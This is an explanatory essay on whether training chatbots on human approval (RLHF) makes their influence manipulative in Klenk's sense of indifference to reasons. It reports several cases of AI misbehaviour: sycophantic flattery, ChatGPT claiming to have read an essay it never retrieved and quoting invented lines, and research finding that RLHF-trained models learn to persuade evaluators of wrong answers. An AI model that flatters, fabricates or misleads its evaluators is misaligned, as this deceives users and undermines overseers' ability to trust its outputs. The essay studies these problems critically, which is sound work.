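# Does training chatbots on human approval make their influence indifferent to reasons?

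## How chatbots are trained on human approval, and what it means to be indifferent to reasons

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, partly on human judgement. People mark the replies they prefer, and training makes similar replies more likely. Approval training means any training in which developers use human preference ratings, or a model that predicts those ratings, to select among a model's replies. Its main form is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

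Some advertisers and most con artists choose their words for their effect on an audience. On one philosophical account, manipulation is wrong because the manipulator picks whatever works, without regard to whether it shows people good reasons. Whether a chatbot trained on human approval fits that description depends on how the training works and on what the account requires.

### From a base model to a chatbot

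Developers begin with a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further, answers in two sentences and gives the dates of Bush's two terms.

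The first round of further training is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example replies, written by people or by existing models, and train the model to imitate them word by word, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. The preference stage comes next and works on whole replies. A rater (anyone, paid annotator or ordinary user, whose comparisons or scores of replies are used in training) reads a prompt with two possible replies and picks the better one. In Lambert's example, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other says that the stress is normal and suggests one quick practice run and then rest. The advice is nearly the same, but the tone differs. In Lambert's view, the preference stage is largely about such differences, which are hard to write down as rules. Comparison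 suits them because it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

Training keeps little of what the rater thought. Annotators often mark their preference on a scale of five or eight points, from strongly favouring one reply to strongly favouring the other, and an early interface at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, also left room for notes. Developers then usually record only which reply won, discarding the strength of the preference and the rater's reasons. The winning reply only had to be preferred to the alternative, so both may have been wrong.

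Raters cannot judge every reply that a training run produces, so developers fit a reward model, which learns from the raters' choices to give any reply a score. In practice it is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and reply into a single number. The standard way of fitting it goes back to a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The model assumes that each reply has a hidden strength. The chance that a judge prefers reply A to reply B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of each reply is written as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, the formula becomes

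$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The predicted chance that raters choose A depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is even. If A scores 1 point higher, raters should choose it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95 per cent. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these predictions, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

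To fit the reward model, developers minimise $-\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$ over all the recorded comparisons. If the model scores the chosen reply 2 points above the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen reply 2 points below, the penalty is about 2.13, and the fitting procedure shifts the scores to reduce it. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores come to match the raters' choices as well as one number per reply allows.

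*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a single score presupposes consistent tastes: if raters prefer A to B and B to C, the formula requires them to prefer A to C. The score also has no fixed subject matter. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of the theory, it represents whatever aspects of a reply the raters were using on the sampled material, and the comparisons do not determine it outside that material. The formula uses the same term whether a reply won because it laid out the evidence well or because it was pleasant to read.

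In the last step the developers train the chatbot itself against the reward model. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Left unchecked, this would drag the model towards any oddity that happens to score well, so the developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) states the usual objective, which for a given prompt $x$ comes to

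$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the chatbot under training, meaning the probabilities that it assigns to each possible reply $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the first has moved from the second, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The objective has an exact solution, though real training only approximates it:

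$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each reply's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its score. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give two replies whose scores differ by 1, so that raters would favour the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained model gives that reply 2.7 times as often as the other, which matches the raters' split. With $\beta$ at 0.2, it gives that reply about 148 times as often. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or selection pushes a model towards high-scoring replies, and a smaller $\beta$ means more of it. Shapira and co-authors have proved theorems about how this pressure affects the habits that raters reward.

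Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the same mathematics to adjust the chatbot directly from pairs of chosen and rejected replies. Raters' choices still determine which replies the training favours, so DPO on human comparisons is also approval training.

### Who does the rating

"Approval" covers several signals that differ in who judges and what the judge sees, and some are better documented publicly than others.

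Paid annotators are the classic source of human preference data. A developer hires a specialist company, agrees on detailed written instructions with it, and receives comparisons in weekly batches. Lambert describes a six-week contract worth about half a million dollars, and in his 2026 edition he reports that professional workforces produce the datasets behind the most popular models. He also lists whether annotators follow the instructions or their own values as an open question. This matters here because developers can instruct raters to reward accuracy and sound argument. Outsiders can seldom check whether raters do so, because as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected that data.

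Volunteers cast the votes on public comparison sites. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor puts a question to two models, reads both replies and picks a winner or declares a tie. Lambert presents these votes as a way of evaluating finished models, and whether developers feed such preferences back into training varies with the application. Even so, a developer who chooses between candidate models by how well they do with voters is selecting for approval, but between whole models instead of individual replies.

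Chatbot users give feedback inside the product by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply and, occasionally, by choosing between two answers when asked. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes thumbs signals as part of how the company teaches its models to apply the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour. (Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the facts or good judgment do not warrant it.) OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, which the company soon withdrew, added a reward signal based on thumbs data. The same document says that OpenAI tests candidate models on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage. Unlike an annotator's comparison, a thumb rates a single reply, and it comes from the person whom that reply addressed and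 may just have influenced.

AI judges are language models that compare or score replies, often using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for a good answer. Lambert counts rubrics written for individual prompts among the forms of AI feedback that developers use in training, and he reports that many newer teams skip human data in favour of AI feedback or ready-made reward models. He says it is unknown how the makers of the latest models divide the work between human and AI judges. An AI judge falls under approval training only if its developers fitted it to human ratings. One that checks whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous drug interaction applies a written standard, which may have little to do with what readers enjoy.

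Human approval is also only part of what shapes a current chatbot. Some training uses verifiable reward, in which the signal comes from an automatic check of correctness, such as a unit test for code or the known answer to a maths problem. Lambert describes this as the newest kind of further training, with RLHF now one component among others. OpenAI says its reward signals try to capture whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. It adds that the choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's final behaviour. Training on approval is therefore a matter of degree, and for most commercial models the public does not know the degree.

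### The indifference criterion

Under the indifference criterion in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024), influence is manipulation if it meets two conditions. First, it is purposeful, meaning that it aims at some effect on a person. A very tall man who intimidates people just by walking in does not meet this condition, because the effect is accidental. Second, the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of means. Revealing reasons means influencing people by showing them considerations that really bear on what to believe, feel or do.

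The second condition concerns why the influencer chose this means over others. Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, gives the example of a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write a message that seems to come from a child in distress, so that a worried parent will send money. On this account, the message is manipulative because the fraudster wants the money and would use any other message that worked equally well, not because the message is false. Lies and appeals to emotion are common signs of this attitude but are not essential to it. Even a sound argument can be manipulative if the speaker chose it only because it would work, as with the politician described by the philosopher Moti Gorin.

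Manipulation can also leave a person with a true belief. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, retells Othello, where Iago plants the false idea that Othello's wife has betrayed him. If she had betrayed him, the belief would have been true, but Othello could still complain about how he came by it. So the accuracy of a chatbot's reply does not by itself settle whether the reply meets the criterion.

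Klenk argued in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is careless influence, and used the term "negligence" in the 2022 chapter. "Careless" was misleading because it suggested lazy people who do not think ahead, whereas manipulators often plan every word. Iago, for example, is clever and deliberates at length about how to move Othello, but he does not care whether Othello sees any real reason for what he comes to believe. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) therefore adopts "indifferent", which describes this lack of concern without implying sloppiness about anything else.

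The change of word also makes the account easier to apply to machines, as does Klenk's reading of the purpose required by the first condition. He treats it as a function rather than something in a person's mind. If a subscription service makes cancelling slow and tiresome, the function of that design is to keep customers in, and this explains why the design is there, whether or not anyone at the company set out to trap people. Similarly, a video site's recommender system meets both conditions when it offers the next video to hold the viewer's attention and not to show the viewer any reason for watching it.

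Without the functional reading, much automated influence would not count as indifferent to reasons. Klenk's article on generative AI describes software that tests several versions of a web page on visitors and automatically puts the winner live. The owner wants sales and may never look at the details. If the winning version contains a deceptive trick, the test selected it because it worked, and nobody intended it. Approval training similarly generates variants, measures how people respond and keeps what does well. A web-page test usually counts purchases or clicks, while a rater can give a considered verdict. But in both cases the explanation lies in a selection procedure, and any one person's intentions may explain very little. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, highlights the same problem of how to evaluate cases where an AI system misleads people and no identifiable human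 intention accounts for it.

Klenk leaves open whether manipulation is always wrong, and grants that manipulative means can serve good ends, such as healthier habits. On this account, a chatbot could manipulate people for their own benefit.

### Rival accounts of manipulation

Three other accounts compete with the indifference criterion, and each would sort chatbot replies differently.

Susser and co-authors defend the hidden-influence account, which holds that manipulation is influence that the target is not aware of, or could not easily become aware of. The indifference criterion does not require the influence to be hidden, since an estate agent who fills a kitchen with the smell of fresh cookies is manipulating house buyers even if they know why the agent did it.

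On the bypassing-rationality account, manipulation bypasses a person's conscious deliberation. Klenk objects that this account leaves out charm and peer pressure and wrongly counts testimony as manipulation, where people believe something because a source they consider credible says it. He therefore asks why the influencer chose a particular means, rather than which mental processes the influence works through.

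Robert Noggle's trickery account defines manipulation by the intention to make someone violate a norm of belief, desire or emotion, as when a scammer intends to instil a false belief. The indifference criterion does not require such an intention, so it can apply to the web-page test and to a chatbot that has no intentions.

The choice between these accounts affects what would count as a remedy. If manipulation had to be hidden, telling users that ratings shaped the replies would do much to end it. Under the indifference criterion, telling them would not make the replies any less manipulative, because the replies would still be produced in the same way.

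### Applying the criterion to a trained chatbot

Klenk's argument was not originally aimed at approval training. In his 2024 article, he says that systems such as ChatGPT could not yet tune their output towards goals other than predicting text, and he treats chatbots optimised for influence as a future possibility. The first claim fits a base model better than ChatGPT, whose success on release Lambert credits to RLHF. Klenk does discuss human feedback, but as a possible remedy, in which people label replies as manipulative and training then removes them. He doubts that this would be reliable, since people have a questionable record of spotting manipulation and their judgements often differ from those of philosophers.

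He is more certain that the words alone don't show whether a remark is manipulative. "You promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, and to tell which, one has to know how it came to be said. For a chatbot, that means looking at the training that made this reply more probable than the others, as well as at transcripts.

For doubtful cases, Klenk suggests comparing what the system said with what it would have said if its aim had been to reveal reasons to the user. A discrepancy would point to indifference. The test is hard to run because it requires agreement on what counts as revealing reasons, and Klenk concedes that this part of his account is unfinished. He also concedes that the criterion might class every generative AI system as manipulative, which would make it useless for telling acceptable systems from the rest.

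In the formula for the trained model, a reply's probability depends on how likely the starting model was to give it and on its score. The score summarises what raters chose, and they chose on grounds, good or bad, that the training never recorded. An explanation of any particular reply can stop at the score or go on to those grounds. So when a reply shaped by ratings sways a user, did the model give that reply rather than another because the reply won approval, by whatever means, or because it showed people good reasons?

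## The case that approval training makes chatbots indifferent to reasons

A critic of approval training would answer that the reply won approval, and that its power to show people reasons has no place in the explanation. The argument combines Klenk's criterion with a claim about selection:

1. Approval training strengthens the kinds of reply that win raters' approval and weakens the kinds that do not.
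2. When a process keeps something because of an effect it has, producing that effect is what the thing is for.
3. Winning approval is not the same as revealing reasons.
4. So the aim of revealing reasons does not explain why a chatbot gives one reply and not another, and its influence on users meets the indifference criterion.

Suppose a user wants to leave a salaried job and spend £40,000 of savings on a van that delivers hot breakfasts to offices. The user expects 120 orders a day at a profit of £2 each, which would cover fixed costs of £150 a day. But one driver can reach only about 40 customers before everyone has eaten, so the business would lose £70 a day. The user asks a chatbot for an opinion. It could call the idea bold, praise the user's energy and suggest a catchier name, or it could point out the limit of 40 deliveries and calculate the loss. Of 100 raters comparing these replies,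 60 choose the flattering one and 40 choose the candid one.

### From selection to purpose

Training works roughly as the argument describes, except that it keeps tendencies, such as opening with praise, rather than finished replies. It can also exaggerate the raters' preference. If the starting model was equally likely to give either reply about the van, and β is 0.2, a 60–40 preference for flattery produces a model that flatters about 88 per cent of the time under the formula for the trained model. The ratings are only part of the explanation, because other reward signals may discourage flattery.

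The step from selection to purpose has a long history in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, many philosophers who explain mental content through biology hold that a thing's function is whatever natural selection or a similar process selected it for. Garson's *Functions and Populations* (2024) gives the example of zebra stripes. Stripes deter biting flies, and striped zebras left more offspring for that reason, so the stripes' function is to deter flies, although nobody designed them. Klenk wants a notion of purpose that does not require intentions, and this theory supplies one. He does not commit himself to it, however, and also mentions that an artefact can get its goals from the uses people make it for.

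Older versions of the theory cover only things that reproduce, and a chatbot's tendencies don't. Garson requires only that one thing outlast its rivals because of something it does, as when an infant learns that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a softer one. Reinforcement learning looks much like the infant's case.

Critics of this wider theory object that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but their hardness isn't there for the purpose of resisting erosion. Garson responds that the theory applies only to populations whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. A chatbot's tendencies seem to meet this condition, since the probabilities of all possible replies to a prompt must add up to one, so more flattery means less candour.

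But the zebra example also raises a problem for the charge. Stripes are for deterring flies, even though selection favored them because striped zebras left more offspring. If approval plays the role in training that offspring play in evolution, then a tendency's purpose is whatever it does that earns approval. The flattering tendency earned its 60 votes by making the plan's owner look good, while the candid tendency earned its 40 by showing why the plan fails, which reveals reasons. Different tendencies would then have different purposes, and the charge would be true of some replies but not others.

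The critic can respond by looking at the whole procedure instead of a single tendency. Klenk imagines a political trickster who discovers that voters are rational and fully informed. The trickster would switch to good arguments and, in Klenk's view, would still be manipulating people, because only effectiveness guided the switch. Approval training likewise keeps whatever raters reward, whether sums or praise. Klenk's criterion concerns what explains the choice of means, and in approval training the procedure selects the means, so applying the criterion to the whole procedure seems the better reading of him.

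The argument also risks counting ordinary teaching and conversation as manipulation. People learn how to talk partly from other people's reactions, and a teacher naturally repeats the explanations that go down well with a class. She isn't manipulating her students if she would drop a popular explanation on finding that it was wrong. The critic therefore has to show that nothing in a chatbot's training has the same effect as the teacher's concern for getting things right. Instructions to raters might have that effect, as might a separate reward for accuracy or the raters' own dislike of bad arguments. Whether any of them does depends on the particular training run, so describing training as "selection" doesn't settle the question.

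### Approval, reasons and the user

In the van example, 60 raters preferred a reply that gave the user no reason to believe anything about the business, which shows that people can approve of a reply without being given reasons. *Truthful AI* (2021) offers an explanation, comparing training on human reactions to the way writers learn which headlines get clicks. Some readers care about truth, but checking a claim takes time, and it is easier to judge whether something is witty or appealing. The prediction covers only certain tasks, such as writing adverts and headlines, where people are unlikely to penalise falsehood reliably.

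DeVilling (2025) makes a much stronger version of the argument in *The Polite Liar*, a single-author preprint. He argues that raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, that none of these indicates whether an answer is true, and that training therefore does not push the model toward truth. He calls the result structural indifference. In support, he cites a 2023 study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to physicians' answers for quality and empathy. The study did not separately check accuracy.

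That evidence shows that people can prefer an answer without knowing whether it is right, but it does not show that truth has no effect on their preferences, and that stronger claim is hard to sustain. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that training on human demonstrations and rankings made OpenAI's InstructGPT models more truthful than GPT-3. The demonstrations may explain some of the improvement, and a truthful reply can still fail to give reasons, but the improvement would be unexpected if truth had no effect on the rankings. DeVilling himself wants developers to teach raters to penalise unjustified assertions, which would be pointless if ratings could not reflect whether an assertion is justified.

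Winning approval is different from revealing reasons, but a reply can do both. The charge of indifference therefore depends on the further claim that raters' sensitivity to reasons, where they have it, is too weak to explain which replies training reinforces.

Who gives the approval also matters, because under the indifference criterion manipulation has to aim at an effect on its target. When users give the approval through thumbs-up ratings, the person who approves is also the person influenced. A flattering reply earns the rating by making the user feel that the plan is sound, so that feeling is part of how the reply succeeds. A paid annotator has no savings at stake and judges the reply as an outsider. Training on annotators' choices selects for what looks good to them, and the effect on the user may be closer to a by-product. The charge of manipulation is therefore stronger against training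 on users' ratings than against training on annotators' comparisons, at least where annotators do not simply imagine what a user would enjoy.

### Klenk on training from ratings

Klenk does not make this argument, and it conflicts with his claim that ChatGPT could not yet pursue goals beyond predicting text. His example of a chatbot tuned for its effect is a future customer-service application that optimises for sales. Yet in the same article he cites the InstructGPT paper both for a method that trains a model on human rankings and for the claim that leading systems essentially predict the next piece of text. That method already gives a model another goal, a high score from a predictor of human preferences. It was also effective, since people preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model to those of a version of GPT-3 with over a hundred times as many parameters.

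The charge therefore applies to chatbots already in use a description that Klenk reserved for future ones. It needs no new principle, because he already accepts that a system optimised for its effect on people may manipulate them without anyone intending it. His article leaves open whether winning approval is the relevant kind of effect.

His suggestion that ratings might help to remove manipulation is compatible with the charge, because the two concern different questions to the rater. Raters cast the 60 votes for flattery when asked which reply was better, and they might answer differently if asked whether either reply was manipulative. But the flattering reply contains no obvious lie or threat, and Klenk's doubts about people's ability to spot manipulation apply fully to something as ordinary as a compliment. Even a filter that worked would select for replies that do not strike raters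 as manipulative, so subtler manipulation would pass.

He warns that relying on people's reactions could fail if a system gradually changed its users' idea of what counts as manipulation. Users who came to accept hidden influence as fair persuasion would rate it favourably. He also recalls Microsoft's early chatbot Tay, which worked at first but went wrong as it adapted to its users. From that case he concludes that developers must keep watching a system after release.

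### The counterfactual test

Klenk's comparison is easy to make in the breakfast van case. Any adviser who aimed to reveal reasons and saw the delivery problem would have mentioned it. The flattering reply leaves it out, which is a sign of indifference on Klenk's proposal.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) discusses an even clearer example from a real conversation, which the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she supplied a link, ChatGPT called the essay "a stunning piece", although it had not retrieved the text. Later it claimed to have read every word and quoted lines that she had never written. A system that aimed to give her reasons for choosing one essay over another would have had to tell her that it could not read them.

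The test is less decisive than these cases suggest. A discrepancy can come from ignorance, because a weak model might miss the limit of 40 deliveries however its developers trained it. A match also proves little, because once voters become rational, Klenk's trickster gives the same speech as an honest candidate.

A better version of the test changes something irrelevant to the merits and checks whether the verdict changes. One could submit the van plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. A good adviser might soften the tone for the owner, but would find the same £70 loss in both cases. Stone and Stojnić cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that many chatbots give more positive feedback on things the user is invested in. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found in controlled experiments that the way users phrase their input affects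 how sycophantic the reply is. If phrasing alone changes the assessment, the assessment depends partly on something other than the reasons for it.

These comparisons vary the prompt. Varying the aim of the training is closer to what Klenk has in mind. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared training a model on an ordinary, imperfect reward with training it on one that scored whether the answer was correct. Human evaluators then judged answers to 160 questions. Training for correctness made the answers more accurate, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right rose much less than it did under the ordinary reward. The paper concludes that the ordinary reward had led the model to exploit human weaknesses and to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong.

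This is good evidence that the choice of reward, and not only the model's ignorance, explains some misleading answers. It does not show what a model trained to give reasons would have said. On the question-answering task, the correctness reward depended only on whether the answer was right, not on the explanation. The explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. In programming, by contrast, evaluators became more confident and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rewarding correctness is therefore different from rewarding a model for revealing reasons, and Klenk's comparison requires a model that neither the approval reward nor the correctness reward was designed to produce.

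### Bullshit, and chatbots as bullshitters

The best-known idea related to Klenk's is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter does not care what is true. In a passage reproduced in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Frankfurt adds that bullshit need not be false and that bullshitters may not intend to deceive anyone about the facts. But they always misrepresent what they are up to. A friend who calls the van plan brilliant without reading it is bullshitting, even if the plan turns out to be good.

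Klenk treats bullshit as one kind of manipulation. Bullshit is indifference to truth, and only statements can be true or false, but people can also manipulate one another without stating anything, for example with a pleasant smell or a cancellation page that wears customers down. Klenk's example of fake news is a borderline case. People often share it to show which group they belong to, so their choice has little to do with whether it is true or whether they want to deceive anyone. The distinction matters for flattery because words like "bold" and "energetic" are hard to call false, which makes a test of concern for truth of little use. One can still ask whether those words gave the user any reason to invest £40,000.

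Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Frankfurt's notion of bullshit to ChatGPT in 2024. They distinguish hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's motives, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind, but more tentative about the hard kind, because that depends on whether a program can have intentions. Their main reason is that language models are designed to produce likely and convincing text. Judith Simon makes a similar argument in *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, on the Blog of the APA, and describes a correct answer from such a system as a matter of luck.

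Others blame approval training. DeVilling faults the reward and calls the result bullshit without a bullshitter, since no one in particular need be indifferent to truth. He relates his argument to McKenna's work on systems optimised to convince, which McKenna calls "sophistry on steroids". *Machine Bullshit* (2025) goes further than DeVilling in one respect, by treating AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, and it reports that RLHF correlates with more indifference to truth.

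The version of the case that rests on text prediction tends to assume that a language model deals only in patterns of words and has no contact with what the words are about. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) makes a serious reply, arguing that models can have internal states and outputs that are about the world. It illustrates the assumption with an octopus that taps an undersea cable, learns the statistics of two castaways' messages and begins to answer them without ever having seen a coconut, but it rejects the lesson usually drawn from the story. Cojocariu writes in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (2026) that this position relies on conditions that include a history of selection and the function of tracking features of the world. Cojocariu objects that adding another description of how words connect to things does not connect them.

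Nobody has settled this dispute, but appeals to selection can support either side. If training to predict text favoured some internal states because they tracked facts, then by Garson's reasoning tracking facts is one of their functions. A critic who appeals to selection to show that the function of chatbots is to win approval cannot consistently ignore selection for tracking facts.

Stone and Stojnić avoid the question of machine minds by holding that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings whether or not the chatbot has intentions. They add that accepting this does not mean endorsing the sentences' content. Their position suits the charge well. The complaint about Guinzburg's essay makes sense only if "a stunning piece" has its normal meaning, and so sets a standard that ChatGPT could not meet without the text.

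### Whether approval training is a narrower ground

Klenk worries about classing every generative system as manipulative, and arguments from text prediction make that worry especially serious because all language models begin as text predictors. DeVilling's illustration shows how easily the effects of text prediction and approval training are confused. A user asks a commercial model for the current time in Tokyo. The model gives a precise time and acknowledges having no access to a clock only after the user challenges it. DeVilling blames RLHF, but a model that had never been trained on ratings could also produce a plausible time, and one conversation cannot separate the two causes.

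Klenk's first condition, that manipulative influence aims at an effect on someone, separates base models from approval-trained ones in principle. A base model is trained to match what people have written, regardless of how any reader would respond. If someone reads its output and comes away with a false belief, that belief is a side effect, like the alarm a very tall man causes by walking into a room. Approval training adjusts the model according to how people respond, which gives its influence an aim. A base model may be as indifferent to reasons as any system could be, but without that aim its indifference is not manipulation.

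The criticism then excludes base models and models whose further training used only automatic checks of correctness. It still covers many chatbots, since developers commonly use human preferences at some stage of development. If any amount of approval training were enough, Klenk's worry would arise again for nearly every commercial product.

The useful distinctions are between kinds of approval training. One developer might train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users who have just read a compliment about their own plans. Another might use the same loss function and algorithm but pay annotators to compare replies, telling them to check the figures and mark down any reply that overlooks a fatal flaw. With the first developer, the candid reply about the van would lose for the reason the critic gives. With the second, it would win because it showed that one driver can make only 40 deliveries,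 and the critic would have to explain why a process that selected it on those grounds was indifferent to reasons.

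## The case that approval from thoughtful raters follows reasons indirectly

The defence of approval training starts with that second developer. Its chatbot tends to give candid replies because annotators preferred them, and the annotators preferred them because the sums were right and the user needed to know. The score only conveys the annotators' judgement to the model, so good reasons ultimately explain the candid replies.

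Defenders make their strongest case by accepting most of what the critic claims about selection, including that training keeps whatever raters approve of. But thoughtful people often approve of an argument because it is sound, and to that extent training keeps sound arguments. This is indirect reason-tracking, in which a chatbot follows good reasons only because its raters respond to them.

Klenk's own examples can also support the defence. He objects that a video site's recommender system never checks whether an extremist video gives the viewer any reason to watch it. In approval training a person does check, and the developer may be paying them to do so. Klenk adds that what matters is whether revealing reasons plays a decisive role in the choice of influence. It does when an annotator rejects a flattering reply because it leaves out the delivery limit.

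### What developers tell raters

Klenk's criterion concerns aims, and a developer's written instructions to raters are good evidence of its aims. According to the InstructGPT paper, the researchers told raters in the final evaluation that a truthful reply contains accurate information and does not mislead the user. They also told raters that, for most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness. A developer who gives those instructions is using approval partly to measure whether replies mislead people.

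The same paper reports that, for the ratings used in training, the researchers gave raters a different order of priorities, with helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. A rater who followed this order could prefer a useful reply with a small error to an accurate but less useful one. The model's gains in truthfulness suggest that raters often rewarded truth anyway.

OpenAI published a more recent document, its Model Spec, in 2024, and said it intended the document to guide raters as well as its own researchers. Later versions include a rule against sycophancy. If raters apply that rule, the flattering reply about the van should lose even when a rater enjoys reading it.

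Instructions to raters explain a chatbot's replies only if raters follow them. As Klenk points out, the InstructGPT researchers themselves recognised that the quality of ratings may depend on personal and situational factors. A tired or hurried annotator may go by general impression rather than the guidelines.

Rewarding true replies also does not ensure that they reveal reasons. Klenk's preprint *Interpersonal Manipulation*, which develops an earlier version of his account, describes influence as revealing reasons if it helps people do what reasons support, and do it because they recognise those reasons. Warnings and displays of emotion can qualify, as can arguments. "This plan will lose money" is true and might save the user £40,000, but a user who trusts the verdict without seeing the delivery limit has not recognised the reason for it. A developer who wanted the chatbot to reveal reasons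 would have to ask raters which reply better helps the user see why the plan fails.

### Gorin's politician

Even if the instructions were perfect and raters followed them perfectly, the defence would still face the problem of the politician who uses sound arguments only because they work. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that manipulation does not always bypass or subvert people's ability to reason. The philosopher Claudia Mills had remarked that manipulators treat reasons as levers and judge them by their effect, and concluded that they pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin replies that people who care only about the effect will use good reasons whenever those work better.

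Gorin's example is Candidate Green, who runs for president solely to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she would lose if she campaigned mainly on that, so she asks polling experts which issues matter most to voters. She adopts the most popular positions on everything else, whether or not she agrees with them, argues for them persuasively and wins. Even if the popular policies were also the right ones, and her supporters therefore voted for good reasons, Gorin thinks she manipulated them because she chose her platform strictly for its popularity.

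Klenk's preprint gives a simpler case. A politician who does not care about the environment finds that voters care strongly about it, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins. Klenk counts her as manipulative because she did not ultimately choose her arguments for the reasons they revealed. She tracks reasons indirectly, as the defence describes. If she manipulates her voters, then showing that a chatbot tracks reasons indirectly does not clear it of manipulation.

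One possible answer is that Klenk's politician does not manipulate anyone. Readers may be more confident that Gorin's darker cases involve manipulation. In one, a man who hopes to inherit from his cousin gives him powerful arguments against the existence of God, knowing that the cousin will kill himself if they persuade him. Even there, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* makes its conclusion conditional on accepting Gorin's description of the man as manipulative. The politician wishes her voters no harm and gives them good arguments for something they already care about, so it is easier to doubt that she wrongs them.

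The defence can also accept Klenk's verdict on the politician but deny that the chatbot is in her position. Gorin's characters are unsettling partly because they have hidden plans. Green conceals an environmental programme that most of her voters oppose. In another case, someone gives a friend two months of sensible advice and sound arguments so that the friend will later believe an outrageous lie. Gorin thinks the good advice is already manipulative, even if the speaker has to leave the country before telling the lie. Approval training does not in itself give a chatbot a hidden plan. But Klenk's politician has no hidden programme either, so she is closer to the chatbot than Gorin's characters are.

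A more important difference is that a politician can't choose her voters, while developers recruit their annotators and tell them what to look for. If she could, and picked people who check figures and punish bad arguments, it would be hard to accuse her of not caring whether her arguments were good. The same defense applies to developers who select annotators for their care and knowledge, but not to those who train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from whichever users leave them, because those developers didn't choose their raters.

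A politician can also drop her arguments as soon as the crowd stops listening. Developers do not retrain a finished chatbot for each new user, so it is more like a speech written for a critical audience and then given everywhere. But they may keep training it on ratings from new audiences, and even a finished model responds to cues from the user. Dubois and colleagues found that phrasing affects sycophancy, which suggests that some models adjust to what a user seems to want.

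### How strong the link has to be

If careful raters chose the replies that training reinforced, then reasons partly explain the chatbot's behaviour. This refutes the claim that approval training has no connection with reasons, but it does not meet Klenk's standard, because reasons also help explain what his politician says.

The link between approval and reasons might still break if raters were less careful. Klenk captures this worry in a condition that manipulators fail, which is that the influencer would have chosen a different method if the one used had not revealed reasons. Whether the politician fails this condition depends on how careful we imagine her voters to be. If they stay as careful as they are, a speech without reasons would lose, so she would not give it. But she would give whatever speech moved them if they became careless. Klenk's verdict that she fails the condition therefore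 makes sense only if we count the possibility of careless voters.

The same test applies to the van. Suppose that annotators who do the sums always choose the candid reply, while 80 per cent of those who skip the sums choose the flattering one. If half of 100 annotators do the sums, the candid reply gets 60 votes, 50 from them and 10 from the others. If only a quarter do the sums, it gets 40. The two replies tie when 37.5 per cent do them. On the same assumptions as before, including a β of 0.2, 60 votes produce a chatbot that is candid about 88 per cent of the time, and 40 votes produce one that is candid about 12 per cent of the time. The algorithm and the instructions could be identical in both cases, because the difference comes entirely from how many annotators did the sums.

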